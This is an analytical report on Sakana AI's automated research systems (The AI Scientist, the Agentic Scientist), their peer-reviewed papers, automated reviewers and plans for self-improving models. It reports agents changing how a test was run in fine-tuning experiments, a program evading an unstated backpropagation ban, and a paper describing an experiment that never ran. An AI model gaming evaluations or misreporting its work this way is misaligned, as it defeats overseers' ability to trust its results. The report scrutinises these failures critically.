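Yamada and colleagues compare their role to that of a professor who decides which students' work is ready to submit. They point out that the system would have produced the same papers without this selection, along with many others. That is a fair defence of the claim that the system can write an acceptable paper, but they did not try to measure how often it does. Jeff Clune, one of the project's leaders, put the cost at about $140 per paper, according to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready*. That figure probably excludes the runs the team discarded.

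The workshop received 43 submissions, including the three from The AI Scientist. Reviewers knew that some papers might come from an AI system but not which ones, and they could decline to review such papers. A paper about a new training penalty received 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which put it in roughly the top 45%. The crop-pest paper received 3, 7 and 4. The paper on mislabelled training data received a 3 from two reviewers, one of whom called it unfinished.

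The team had agreed beforehand to withdraw any accepted paper, because researchers had not yet settled whether AI-written work belongs in the scientific record. The organizers therefore skipped the meta-review, the last stage. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that they could in theory have overruled the reviewers at that stage and rejected the paper. But *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026), an account of both versions published in *Nature* in March 2026, reports that the organizers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it.

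Workshops take preliminary work that often isn't ready for the main conference. This one accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% for ICLR's main conference that year. If each of the three papers had a 70% chance of acceptance, there was a 97% chance that at least one would get in, and on average about two would. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Scientific American that a mediocre graduate student could do as well. The team's own reviewers thought one paper was good enough for the workshop and none was good enough for the main conference.

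Sakana AI anticipated criticism for choosing a workshop that welcomes negative results, and argued that science suffers when researchers publish only their successes. That is true, but the choice also helped the system, because an idea that fails can still make a suitable paper there.

### What the reviewers missed

The successful paper was about compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. The system trained networks on short arithmetic expressions and added a penalty for large changes in their internal representation from one symbol to the next, but the penalty did not help. Reviewers liked the clear account of a failed idea but wanted a better explanation of why it should have worked.

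The team then inspected the code and found that it applied the penalty to the embeddings of the input symbols, although the paper said the penalty applied to the network's hidden states. One reviewer's summary repeats the paper's mistake. The training and test data also overlapped. Yamada and colleagues recreated the data with 1,000 training examples and 200 test examples, and put the overlap at about 57% of the test set.

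The code they print suggests the overlap was almost total. It builds expressions such as 3+5 from two digits between 1 and 9. With the two operators used in their check, only 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 expressions are possible. Any given expression has a (161/162)^1000, or about 0.2%, chance of being missing from 1,000 random training examples. The lower figure comes from counting repeated test questions only once, which leaves about 115, and dividing by 200. In this setting a network could answer almost every test question from memory, so the experiment provides very little evidence about generalization.

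The rejected paper on mislabelled data had a worse fault. It reported that temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfident predictions, had brought only limited improvement, but the code defined this correction and never used it. Yamada and colleagues think the LLM that wrote the paper had access to the experimental plans and mistakenly treated this part as completed. One workshop reviewer noticed that the paper left the effect of temperature scaling unclear.

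### Can an LLM judge research?

Checking papers this closely takes people a long time, so the team uses an automated reviewer to compare many papers. In the version described in *Nature*, OpenAI's o4-mini writes five independent reviews of a paper. An LLM then combines them into one decision, as a senior reviewer would at a conference.

Lu and colleagues tested this reviewer on papers submitted to ICLR, which publishes its decisions. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. A reviewer that rejects everything scores 50%. The human comparison comes from a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS sent about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees.

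| Reviewer and papers | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it accepts | Accepted papers it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human committees, NeurIPS 2021 | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| First version (GPT-4o), own verdicts, ICLR 2022 | 60% | 4% | 76% |
| First version (GPT-4o), accepting scores of 6 or more, ICLR 2022 | 65% | 31% | 39% |
| *Nature* version (o4-mini), ICLR 2017–2024 | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| *Nature* version (o4-mini), ICLR 2025 | 66% | 52% | 17% |

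The 2025 decisions were made after o4-mini's training data ended, so the model could not have memorized them. Its balanced accuracy was only three points lower on those papers, which suggests memorization had little effect on the earlier result.

Sakana AI says the automated reviewer "matches human performance". Its balanced accuracy does match that of human reviewers, but it accepts more of the papers that a conference rejected and rejects fewer of those that the conference accepted. Suppose a conference receives 100 papers and accepts 32. At the rates for 2025, the automated reviewer would accept about 27 of those 32 and about 35 of the 68 rejected papers, so more than half of its choices would be papers that the conference rejected. At the human rates, a second committee would accept about 15 of the 32 and 12 of the 68. Lu and colleagues caution that the comparison is inexact because the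 two conferences had different papers.

The GPT-4o reviewer was much too strict until the team replaced the reviewer's accept-or-reject decisions with a cutoff score. This strictness probably explains why, in an outside test by Beel and colleagues, the reviewer rejected nine of ten human-written papers, although conferences had accepted five of the ten. It also rejected all seven papers the system had written, but didn't mention their most serious faults.

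The validation is also limited because it used conference submissions rather than papers from The AI Scientist. The automated reviewer reads the finished paper, not the code, so it can flag a weak argument or a small dataset but can't detect that an experiment was never run. Human reviewers usually face the same limit, though they can more often assume that researchers ran the experiments they describe.

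### Do stronger models write better papers?

Lu and colleagues used this automated reviewer to score papers written with LLMs from GPT-4 to Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5. Papers from newer models generally scored higher. In a linear fit, the models' release dates explain about 52% of the variation in scores. On average, the reviewer scored papers from the newest models close to the standard for a workshop.

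Sakana AI calls this "a clear scaling law". The term usually refers to a formula that links performance to a measured quantity, such as training compute, and a release date is a much rougher measure. Each point on the graph is based on only three or six results, and the graph combines both versions of The AI Scientist. If newer LLMs ran mostly in the newer version, part of the rise could come from the better pipeline.

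A second test isolates the effect of tree size more clearly. The team varied the number of experiments in version 2's tree and collected 30 results at each of four sizes. Larger trees earned higher scores, although the averages stayed between about 3 and 4 out of 10. This is good evidence that more search helps, at least in the reviewer's opinion.

Version 2 addressed several weaknesses of the first version by working without a template, inspecting its own graphs, and repeating important experiments. Yet the *Nature* paper lists naive ideas, wrongly implemented methods, inaccurate citations and duplicated figures among the system's common failures. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) says that loose checks in the earlier versions could lead to weak validation and overfitting. The successor system adds an audit of each paper's claims.

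Researchers outside the project were unenthusiastic. Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London told Scientific American the approach had no real novelty, and that she expects people to keep scrutinizing and contributing to research. Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, expects AI-written papers to make things much worse for conferences. Clune agrees there will be a lot of "slop and garbage" at first, but predicts that AI systems will eventually become far better at science than people. Sakana AI watermarks the system's papers and recommends that others do the same. In an editorial reprinted in The Point's *AI scientists are changing research* (2026), *Nature*'s editors called the AI-written paper's finding unusually underwhelming and said they were interested in how the system had produced it.

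### Where the findings go

The AI Scientist does research in machine learning, the field that produced it. For example, its first version wrote papers on learning rates for transformers. As with DiscoPOP, an advance from this research would lead to recursive self-improvement only if someone used that advance to train a better LLM and then used that LLM to run the next round of research.

So far The AI Scientist has changed only the code of small experiments and the text of papers. LLMs judge the experiments and the papers, and people chose which papers to submit. The LLMs' weights, the prompts, the search rules and the reviewer stay the same during a run. People designed version 2, and it uses other companies' LLMs.

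The first version's design included a smaller loop, in which the review scores of finished papers would guide the next ideas. In practice, Lu and colleagues generated ideas without waiting for the reviews, which was faster, and the average score did not fall, so the reviewer's feedback may have been of little use. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026), a comparison of several such systems, lists neither version as having integrated review, probably because the review comes after the paper is finished and doesn't change it.

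In UBC's *Researchers create an "AI Scientist" that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), Clune says it would take "additional research" for the system to build on its own earlier discoveries. The RSI Lab plans to go further and have The AI Scientist build the models that run it. To do that, the system would have to find ideas that also work on large models, but version 2 can test ideas only on networks small enough to train within an hour.

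## What can the Agentic Scientist do, and what still needs people?

In October 2026, Sakana AI released the Agentic Scientist, the open-source successor to The AI Scientist. It uses existing coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to do the research. The system divides a project into stages, runs several agents in parallel and checks their results. People can steer a project or let it run on its own, and Lange and colleagues tried both.

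### From a question to an audited paper

A project starts from a simple working program and an evaluator that scores changed versions of it. A second evaluator can test the winning program after the search. Researchers can write this code themselves, or describe the study in a short brief and have agents draft it. If agents draft it, one designs the experiment, another reviews the design, and a third writes the code. An LLM judges whether the code fits the intended study and whether the two evaluators use separate data. Drafting by agents works for simple tasks such as circle packing but can fail on larger ones.

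Several workers then look for better programs in parallel, each in its own workspace. Every research cycle uses two agents. The ideation agent reads the history of earlier attempts but isn't allowed to run experiments or change code. It writes a hypothesis that an experiment could refute, a plan, and a set of rubrics, which are checks on whether the finished program tests the idea. The execution agent edits the program, runs the evaluator and collects evidence for each rubric. Because the hypothesis and rubrics are written before the experiment, the system has a record of what it was supposed to test. The AI Scientist had no such check when it described a simplified crop-pest experiment as the one it had planned.

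An attempt completes its plan only if it passes every rubric. But even if a program fails the rubrics, it becomes the worker's new best and the starting point for its next cycle if the evaluator accepts it as correct and gives it a higher score. A program that raises the score in some way unrelated to the hypothesis can therefore survive.

After each cycle, the worker adds its conclusions to a shared memory that the other workers read. When the cycles run out, the system studies the best program that any worker produced. Agents propose ablations, and another agent discards those that are irrelevant or impractical. A writing agent then drafts the paper and maps each claim to the file that supports it. An audit agent compares the draft with the data, and the writing agent revises what the audit agent flags. The AI Scientist's automated reviewer read only the finished paper, so this audit can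 catch errors that the reviewer could not.

A separate tool, AutoIllustrate, draws the diagrams. On a benchmark where matching a human-made diagram scores 50, it averaged 37.5, and the best version of a rival tool averaged 25.0.

### A study guided by people

The researchers first used a development version of the system to study how neural networks might learn without backpropagation, the usual training method. Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to an error by passing the error backwards through the network, using the same weights that carried the signal forward. There is little evidence that brains can do this. Biological neurons also follow Dale's principle, under which a neuron's connections either all excite or all inhibit other neurons, whereas a unit in an artificial network can do both.

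Error Diffusion, a method that Isamu Kaneko published on a web page in 2000, avoids backpropagation and follows Dale's principle. Each layer has an excitatory and an inhibitory stream. The weights are never negative, and connections between the streams always subtract. During training, the network sends its output error directly to every layer. Each weight changes according to that error, the activity of the unit before it and the sensitivity of the unit after it.

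Kaneko's method was designed for yes-or-no questions, which produce a single error. A network that sorts images into ten classes produces ten errors, and each unit inside it needs one of them. During its search, the Agentic Scientist developed a rule called modulo error routing, which assigns the errors to units in rotation. Units 3, 13 and 23, for example, all learn from the error for class 3.

The system also found three changes that made training more stable. It widened the curve that turns a unit's input into its activity, subtracted the average error of each batch of images, and started the excitatory weights at three times the strength of the inhibitory ones. The final paper, *Diffusing Blame* (Yamada, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026), reports the accuracy on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), where guessing would score 10%:

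| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Error Diffusion without the three changes | 50.4% | 11.6% |
| Error Diffusion with all three | 96.7% | 61.7% |
| Without the wider curve | 25.3% | 46.6% |
| Without subtracting the average error | 96.4% | 13.8% |
| Without the stronger excitatory start | 96.7% | 56.2% |
| Direct feedback alignment | 97.6% | 69.1% |

Direct feedback alignment, which also avoids backpropagation but ignores Dale's principle, was more accurate on both tasks with about a quarter as many weights. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that 62% on CIFAR-10 is far from competitive with ordinary training. The result is a modest advance over the roughly 55% that earlier work reached with a simpler Error Diffusion network.

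People chose the research question, the starting program and the benchmarks, and wrote the first rubrics. When a loosely worded rubric did not explicitly prohibit backpropagation, the system produced a program that scored 96.94% on MNIST but did not use Error Diffusion. With an explicit ban, it implemented the method correctly and reached 97.6%. Somebody had to think of the ban, because nobody could have spotted the problem from accuracy alone.

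The researchers then moved the best version to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to act by trial and error. They prepared the simulated tasks, and the Agentic Scientist adapted the method to them. In the final paper, Error Diffusion scores higher than backpropagation at controlling a running robot called HalfCheetah (5,494 points to 3,520) and does about as well with the four-legged Ant. It does worse on a humanoid robot and on Craftax, an exploration task.

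### What the reviewers and editors changed

Before submission, people checked the code, the results and every reference. They added statistical tests and changed the claim that Error Diffusion "significantly exceeds" backpropagation to say that it performs "on par". They also removed several citations that did not support the text and added important missing ones, including Kaneko's original page.

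ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, accepted the paper as a talk after three reviews. The first reviewer recommended a strong accept and found the methods and results sound. The second recommended a weak reject, questioned whether the paper belonged at a neural-network venue instead, and asked for clearer notation. The third recommended a weak accept but wanted a more intuitive explanation of how the method works.

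Lange and colleagues counted how much text people changed at each stage, as a share of the text before that stage:

| Stage | Words added | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|
| System's draft to submission | 664 (17.5%) | 405 (10.7%) |
| Submission to final version | 1,329 (32.8%) | 630 (15.6%) |

Based on these counts, about 58% to 71% of the words in the final version come from the system's draft. The exact share depends on whose words the second round of editing deleted. Lange and colleagues describe the human edits as "limited", which fits the first round better than the second. Word counts also don't measure the work of checking the experiments.

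In the second round, the researchers did more than reword the paper. They added reinforcement-learning results that obey Dale's principle, so the reviewers had apparently accepted a paper whose reinforcement-learning networks did not enforce its central constraint. The editing also introduced a mistake. The final paper gives Error Diffusion's Craftax score as 20.9 in one place and 23.0 in another, and the higher figure seems to come from the networks without the constraint. Backpropagation scored 27.0, so the shortfall is 6.1 points, not the 4.0 that the paper lists among its limitations.

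The acceptance is good evidence that the system can produce a draft worth an expert's time, but weaker evidence about what it can do alone, because experts chose the question, ruled out invalid solutions and corrected the claims.

### Two studies the system ran alone

In the autonomous studies, people picked the topic, and the system did the research and wrote the paper. In one study, the system tried to improve Doc-to-LoRA, a Sakana AI method for giving an LLM the contents of a document without putting the text in its prompt. A second network reads the document and produces an adapter, a small set of extra weights for the LLM. For a long document, Doc-to-LoRA makes one adapter for each chunk and combines them, which can make facts from different chunks interfere with each other.

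In the test, the LLM had to report a named number hidden in a text of up to 65,536 tokens, which contained between one and four such numbers. The system started with the Doc-to-LoRA paper and its code. In the run on Claude Opus 5, redesigning the network that makes the adapters gave at most 32% accuracy, and adding training objectives gave 46%. The best way of combining the adapters without using the question reached 51.7%. Choosing adapters by how well their chunks matched the question raised accuracy to 90.8%. Focusing on the most relevant passage and avoiding cutting facts in half raised it to 98.0%.

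The 46-point gain is far too large to be luck, even though most versions were trained only once. The system's explanation is also convincing, since an LLM that receives all the adapters at once often answers with the wrong number from the text. But the new method solves an easier problem than the old one. Doc-to-LoRA can prepare its adapter before anyone asks a question, whereas the new version has to compare every chunk with each question and build the adapter around the relevant passage. Much of the gain comes from searching the text before the LLM answers. The automated review gave the paper 6 out of 10 and included a question about how much this search slows the answer. Lange and colleagues say the method still needs testing on tasks other than this artificial one.

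The goal of the other study was to find a better evolution strategy. This kind of optimizer makes many random variations on its current solution, scores them, moves toward the better ones and adjusts how widely it searches. The standard method is CMA-ES, from 2001. The Agentic Scientist had to write an optimizer containing small neural networks that learn to make these adjustments by training on simple mathematical functions. It then scored each design by how well the trained optimizer taught the simulated Ant robot to move.

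The winning design begins with a simplified CMA-ES and adds networks with 364 learned weights, which can at most double or halve the steps that CMA-ES would take. On a scale where the starting point scores 0 and ordinary CMA-ES scores 1, the design scored 1.191. The system's paper reports that the program still scored 1.107 with the learned adjustments switched off, so the hand-designed method and some fixed additions account for 55.8% of the lead over CMA-ES. That version also finished with a better robot (3,709 points, compared with 3,488), because the learned part mainly speeds up early progress. Few people would have noticed this from the headline score, and it is the best example of what the system's ablation stage can add.

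Lange and colleagues also tested the optimizer on seven control tasks that the search had not used. The table gives the mean result of 16 runs and its standard error. Higher is better:

| Task | CMA-ES | Learned optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,705 ± 20 | 3,449 ± 112 |
| Hopper | 1,464 ± 36 | 861 ± 40 |
| Humanoid | 4,369 ± 106 | 4,683 ± 187 |
| Reacher | −17.0 ± 0.9 | −9.2 ± 0.4 |
| Walker2d | 1,700 ± 43 | 1,770 ± 43 |
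| Fetch | 9.89 ± 0.11 | 9.90 ± 0.13 |
| UR5e | 16.20 ± 0.23 | 16.04 ± 0.18 |

They conclude that the optimizer matches or exceeds CMA-ES on five of the seven tasks, which is fair if "matches" includes UR5e, where its average was slightly lower. But it clearly wins only on Reacher, and it loses just as clearly on Hopper. It probably loses on HalfCheetah too, and the other four are too close to call. The optimizer is a reasonable alternative to CMA-ES, but these results do not show that it is better in general. Lange has added it to evosax, an open-source library of such methods.

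### Improving the training of a language model

The study closest to recursive self-improvement used a task from *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026). An agent has to improve the program that trains a small version of Qwen2.5-Math, an open-weight LLM, to solve competition math problems.

The starting program uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The LLM tries each problem several times, and every correct answer earns a reward of 1. Training makes an attempt more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt is 0.75 above it and each wrong one 0.25 below. The LLM learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves, because every attempt's reward equals the average.

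In its best run, the Agentic Scientist, using Claude Opus 4.7, raised accuracy on the problems that guided its search from about 52.7% to 71.9%. The gain carried over when Lange and colleagues retrained the best programs and tested the resulting models on new problems. The best new program scored 68.0%, compared with 47.8% for the starting program. However, the best program found by two workers used such aggressive settings that training sometimes broke down when the researchers repeated it.

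The improvements came from techniques that researchers had published in the previous year or so. GRPO limits how much the probability of each token can change in one update. If the limit is 20%, a promising token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, so one technique raises the upper limit. Another corrects the way GRPO averages over an answer's length, which can favour long answers. A third keeps only the problems on which the LLM gave both right and wrong answers. The agents could find these techniques on the web or may have known them from training. The Agentic Scientist contributed by testing which ones worked together and tuning the settings.

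That is useful work, and human engineers do a lot of it. But a loop that only combines published techniques would depend on other researchers to keep inventing new ones. The loop also remains open, as it did with DiscoPOP, because the model doing the research isn't the one being improved. Claude edited the training program and Qwen became better at mathematics, but Qwen did none of the research and Claude's weights stayed the same. A recipe for teaching a small model mathematics might not help at all in training an LLM to do research.

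The result was also not the first of its kind. In January 2026, Si and colleagues reported an automated search that raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% of the best student in a Stanford course that had set the same problem. Those figures come from the problems used in the search, so they do not show which system is better. In a harder comparison, Si and colleagues measured how quickly a program could pre-train a small LLM to a given standard. Their search cut the time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but human specialists who had spent a long time on the problem had reached about 2.1 minutes on a public leaderboard.

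Si and colleagues also moved closer to a closed loop by training the LLM that proposes the ideas. They rewarded Qwen3-30B according to how well its ideas worked in experiments. Its average idea improved, but its best ideas did not, because the model converged on a few simple changes that were easy to implement. Research depends much more on the best idea than on the average one, so a loop that trains its own idea generator would have to avoid this convergence.

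### Does the model or the scaffold matter more?

In the largest test, Lange and colleagues ran 70 research projects by giving five tasks, all prepared by people, to each of 14 combinations of an LLM and a harness. The harness is the coding agent's own scaffold, such as Claude Code or the open-source OpenCode. Each project ran for 20 cycles and ended with a paper, which the automated reviewer from the *Nature* study scored.

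Newer LLMs generally earned higher review scores, and this trend was clearer for Anthropic's models than for OpenAI's. The choice of harness mattered less than the choice of LLM. Different harnesses running the same LLM earned similar scores, and their ranking changed with the LLM. OpenCode, for example, ranked last with GPT-5.6-Sol but first with Claude Opus 5.

The 70 projects do not show how much the Agentic Scientist itself contributes, because all of them used it. Lange and colleagues conclude that reliable research depends on how a system organizes its agents as well as on the LLM. A direct test would be to run the same coding agent alone with the same budget. ShinkaEvolve's mixed results against simple sampling are a good reason to run that test.

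Two experiments on the fine-tuning task come closer, although each setting had only three runs. In the first, two workers matched a single worker's best score in less than half the time, but four workers did no better than two. Lange and colleagues suggest that larger groups may converge on the same small improvements. In the second, workers that shared their conclusions progressed faster and had more consistent scores than workers that could not, but the difference between the best final scores was small and not statistically significant. These results suggest that organizing the agents well saves time but does not clearly lead to better programs.

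Among the 70 projects, those with better results tended to get better reviews. The researchers ranked the projects within each task by final performance and by review score. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.44, so one explains about 19% of the variation in the other. The link appeared in four of the five tasks and was nearly absent in the fifth. This is some reassurance that the reviewer does not simply reward good writing, but a stronger LLM probably produces both better programs and better prose, which would create a correlation even if the reviewer ignored the results.

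Some of the papers with the highest review scores also had important weaknesses. One improved a method for breaking an LLM's internal activity into simpler features, cutting its error by 29% to 54%. But the method took about 40 times as long to train, and the features got worse on another measure of quality. A second paper, on making predictions from tables of data, raised accuracy from 60.6% to 77.8% when every class counted equally, but the overall share of correct predictions fell from 78.1% to 76.6%. Whether that is progress depends on how someone plans to use the predictions.

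### What people still have to do

As agents take over the coding, Lange and colleagues expect researchers to spend more time specifying tasks and auditing results. Their experiments show why both are hard. When instructions leave something out, agents may take shortcuts. In some fine-tuning runs, agents changed how the test was carried out, which no rubric prohibited, and the team discovered this only by checking the programs by hand. Agents can also follow instructions too literally. In the same study, Codex kept so strictly to its prompt that it never adjusted the settings after changing the algorithm, which limited its scores.

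People also have to judge whether an idea is new. The system formally searches the literature only when it writes the paper, although its agents often browse the web earlier, and none of its scores measures novelty. Outside reviewers have assessed only the Error Diffusion paper. All the studies concerned machine learning and took place on computers, so they provide little evidence about research that needs a laboratory or human subjects.

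However, agents may be able to help with the auditing. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a system from another group in which scientists choose or replace the hypotheses between rounds. Audit agents trace each claim back to its evidence and repeat the analysis. Scientists who worked with these agents found 14 times as many real errors as scientists who reviewed the work by hand.

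## Which models is the lab building for the loop to improve?

Sakana AI's self-improving systems have mostly run on other companies' LLMs. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Agentic Scientist, for example, both relied on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Sakana AI can rewrite the code around such a model, but it can't edit the weights or repeat the training with different data. The lab plans to build agents that improve the foundation model they run on, so it needs a model it can change.

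Open-weight models, which anyone can download, solve part of the problem. Sakana AI can train their weights further, but it can't go back and change the original developer's decisions about data and network design. For that, it has to train a model from scratch. At the October symposium, Ha named three pillars of Japanese AI sovereignty, according to Sakana AI: orchestration, post-training and pre-training. They differ in how much of a model the company controls:

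| Approach | Model | What Sakana AI can change | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | Fugu | The model that directs the others, but not the outside models it calls | Released |
| Post-training | Namazu | The weights, starting from another developer's model | Released, with an on-premises version of Namazu Small planned |
| Pre-training | Sawara Small | Everything, including the data and training method | Pre-training due to start in December, weights due in spring 2027 |
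| Pre-training | Sawara Large | Everything | Planned |

The lab is also developing world models, which are still at the stage of early experiments.

### Fugu, a model that directs other models

Ha told CNBC that Sakana AI's early choice not to train large foundation models was a deliberate strategy, according to Yang Liang (杨亮, 2026) in *Sakana AI CEO 称基础模型为贬值最快资产*. Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* distinguishes two ways the company has combined existing models instead. In 2024 it used evolution to merge open models into new ones. It then developed AB-MCTS, a search algorithm that repeatedly calls several frontier models and lets them build on each other's answers.

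Sakana AI launched Fugu in mid-2026. The company's *Sakana Fugu* describes it as an LLM trained to call other LLMs from a pool, including copies of itself. A customer sends Fugu a task as if it were a single model, and Fugu selects which models work on the task. One version, Fugu Max, searches for combinations of models that balance performance and cost.

Sakana AI describes Fugu's calls to itself as recursive, but they are not recursive self-improvement. In these calls, one copy of Fugu hands part of a task to another copy. Neither copy's weights change, so Fugu is no better at directing models after the task than before it.

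The company promotes Fugu as a way to avoid depending on any single supplier. If one supplier withdraws a model, Fugu can use another, but it still depends on the suppliers as a group. The model that directs the others is easier to replace. Sakana AI trained a version of it based on Google's open-weight Gemma 4 and reports that this version directed other models about as well as the original. If that result holds more widely, the company could eventually use its own model for this.

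It is hard to tell how much orchestration adds. Fugu-Cyber, a specialized version of Fugu, scored 86.9% on CyberGym and 72.1% on CTI-REALM, two cybersecurity benchmarks. Sakana AI acknowledges that it announced these scores without a baseline or details of the test setup. A useful baseline would be the best single model in Fugu's pool, given the same budget.

### Namazu and the limits of further training

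Post-training follows pre-training and shapes how an LLM answers and what tasks it can do. Sakana AI uses it to adapt open-weight models for Japan under the name Namazu. *Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these have included models from Meta and DeepSeek. Takuya Akiba, the company's chief scientist, said at the symposium that this training reduces geopolitical bias, improves the models' understanding of Japanese culture and makes their communication style more comfortable for Japanese users.

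The newest model, described in Sakana AI's *Sakana Namazu Small* (2026), is an LLM with 30 billion weights, which the company announced on 25 November. Sakana AI started from the pre-trained version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, continued the pre-training, and then did all the post-training itself. The work drew on research that a Japanese government programme had supported.

NVIDIA has its own finished version of Nemotron 3 Nano, so the two companies' later training can be compared from the same starting point. Sakana AI also included Nemotron 3 Super, which is about four times as large. Namazu Small had the highest average over 25 benchmarks, but the results varied a lot:

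| Benchmark | What it tests | Nemotron 3 Nano | Nemotron 3 Super | Namazu Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | 29.3 | 36.1 | 73.5 |
| LLM-jp LongBench | Reading long Japanese texts | 67.0 | 60.0 | 86.0 |
| FRAMES | Combining facts from several sources | 82.2 | 86.0 | 85.0 |
| LongBench v2 | Reasoning over long texts | 44.3 | 53.1 | 45.7 |
| HealthBench | Answering health questions | 47.5 | 53.7 | 40.6 |

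On the nine web-search benchmarks, Namazu Small averaged 59.9 and Nemotron 3 Super averaged 54.6. Without BrowseComp, the lead shrinks from 5.3 points to 1.3. Namazu Small also did worse than the smaller Nemotron on HealthBench. The results are good evidence that Sakana AI can train a model to search the web and use long documents, but they do not show that Namazu Small is better than a model four times its size at most tasks.

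Sakana AI also reports little improvement on questions that the model had to answer from memory. Its results on JFinBench, a benchmark it built for Japanese finance, suggest that such recall matters in that field. Sakana AI collected 321 questions from six professional exams held in 2026 and tested 12 LLMs, none of them its own. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 83.4, and the best model overall, Claude Fable 5, scored 95.8. Most models failed mainly because they did not know enough about Japanese rules, and they made few calculation errors.

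Size appears to help with this kind of knowledge. Among the nine open-weight models, the correlation between score and number of weights was 0.82. Further training helped less in the only direct comparison available. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its developer made by training Kimi K3 further, scored 3.5 points higher than the original. But every score rose when the models could use a terminal and search the web, and the gap between the best open-weight and closed models fell from 12.4 points to 4.4.

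A company can therefore improve a model for Japan by teaching it more facts or by making it better at looking them up. Sakana AI mostly took the second approach with Namazu Small. Pre-training would give it more control over which facts a model learns, although a small model can hold only a limited number.

### Sawara, the first model from scratch

On 26 October 2026, Akiba announced a family of language models, provisionally named Sawara, that the RSI Lab will train from scratch. According to Sakana AI, Akiba called the models "agent-native" because the lab is designing them from the start for coding, reasoning with tools and long tasks.

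Sawara will be the basis for the company's products and its research on self-improvement. Akiba said that knowing the whole model and its training recipe would allow a wider range of RSI research. For example, if Sawara used a published technique in its research, the lab could search the training data to see whether the technique might have come from there.

Sakana also has commercial reasons for building Sawara. Ha told TechCrunch that pre-training was the only thing the company still needed to become "a full-stack company", and that its long-term vision for the model includes manufacturing and robots, according to Faisal. The smaller model is meant to run on customers' own machines, which suits factories, government offices and defence organizations that don't want to send sensitive data to a foreign provider.

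Ha also told CNBC that foundation models are among the fastest-depreciating assets in history, which seems an odd reason to build one. Yang reports, however, that Ha expects training costs to fall too, so that even training from scratch is becoming feasible. EconoTimes' *Sakana AI Names Sakana Sawara as Its Model Pretraining Project* (2026) lists this as one of three reasons the company gave, along with open models catching up with the leading ones and reinforcement learning now being able to tailor models to particular tasks. But the last two developments also make a new model less necessary, since Sakana AI could tailor an open one. The need to control the whole training process is a better reason for an RSI lab to start from scratch. Even if Sawara soon loses its value as a product, the lab will keep the data, the code and a record of which experiments worked.

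### How the lab plans to train it

The RSI Lab has three teams, which work on language models, world models and research on RSI itself. Akiba leads the language-model team. The published version of his talk doesn't include a head count or model sizes. He said he values a high concentration of talent more than a large team, and called his team the most talented he had seen.

Akiba described LLM development as a research competition in which progress depends on compute multiplied by research efficiency, meaning how much a team learns from each experiment. He cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute. Much of the rest goes to trial and error, so choosing better experiments can save a lot of compute.

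According to EconoTimes, the company said AI agents would help plan the pre-training experiments. Akiba gave no measurements of how well they do this. One way to test it would be to give agents and human researchers the same earlier results and compute, then compare the models that their chosen experiments lead to.

The use of agents also affects hiring. Ha said that three years ago the company wanted interns who could come up with ideas, carry out experiments and summarize the results. Agents can now do those tasks, so he wants interns to think like professors who run a research group.

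The lab already uses AI to develop its models, but Akiba said this AI is probably not the lab's own. He hopes Sawara will later do part of the work of developing its successor, which he calls "partial RSI". This would close the loop for Sawara's share of the work. The lab could measure that share by developing some improvements with Sawara and others without it.

Sawara will be the model the lab can change most freely, but the first version will be small, and other companies' models will probably be better researchers. The choice of LLM mattered more than the harness in the Agentic Scientist's tests, so the lab's research may get worse if it gives important work to Sawara too early. But if it keeps using Claude or GPT, the gains in Sawara won't help the next round. One possible compromise, modeled on Fugu, is for Sawara to do the tasks it is good at and pass the rest to stronger models.

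Robert Lange of the RSI research team pointed to another possible advantage of pre-training. He said that about 80% of his research is trial and error, and most of it never appears in a paper. LLM training data therefore contains very little about how researchers recover from a failed idea. A company that chooses its own training data could include records of failed experiments, and the Agentic Scientist produces many. Lange did not say whether the lab plans to train Sawara on them.

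The company is also studying how groups of AI systems might improve together. In autumn 2026 it published *Recursive Self-Improvement through Collective Intelligence*. Sebastian Risi, who works on world models at the lab, said this research aims to make RSI more effective and safer. The Darwin Gödel Machine provides some evidence that groups can make RSI more effective, because its score hardly rose without an archive of different agents.

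The lab planned to begin pre-training Sawara Small in December 2026 and to release its weights in spring 2027 if all went well. Sakana AI still listed Sawara among its unlaunched models in a post on 2 December. EconoTimes' *Sakana AI Plans Sawara Foundation Model for 2027 Release* (2026) also reports that the smaller model will come first. Akiba gave no date for Sawara Large, but Yang reports that the company plans to release it later in 2027. That would leave little time to learn from the small model before training the large one.

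### World models and learning in a dream

The lab's world models predict the results of actions and build on Schmidhuber's 1990 design. In that design, a network called the controller chose the actions. It could try an action in the world model first and avoid it if the model predicted pain or little reward.

A new world model has not learned anything yet, so Schmidhuber gave the controller an incentive to explore, which he called artificial curiosity. He trained the model to reduce its prediction errors and rewarded the controller for actions that increased them. This led the controller to situations that the model predicted poorly and could learn the most from.

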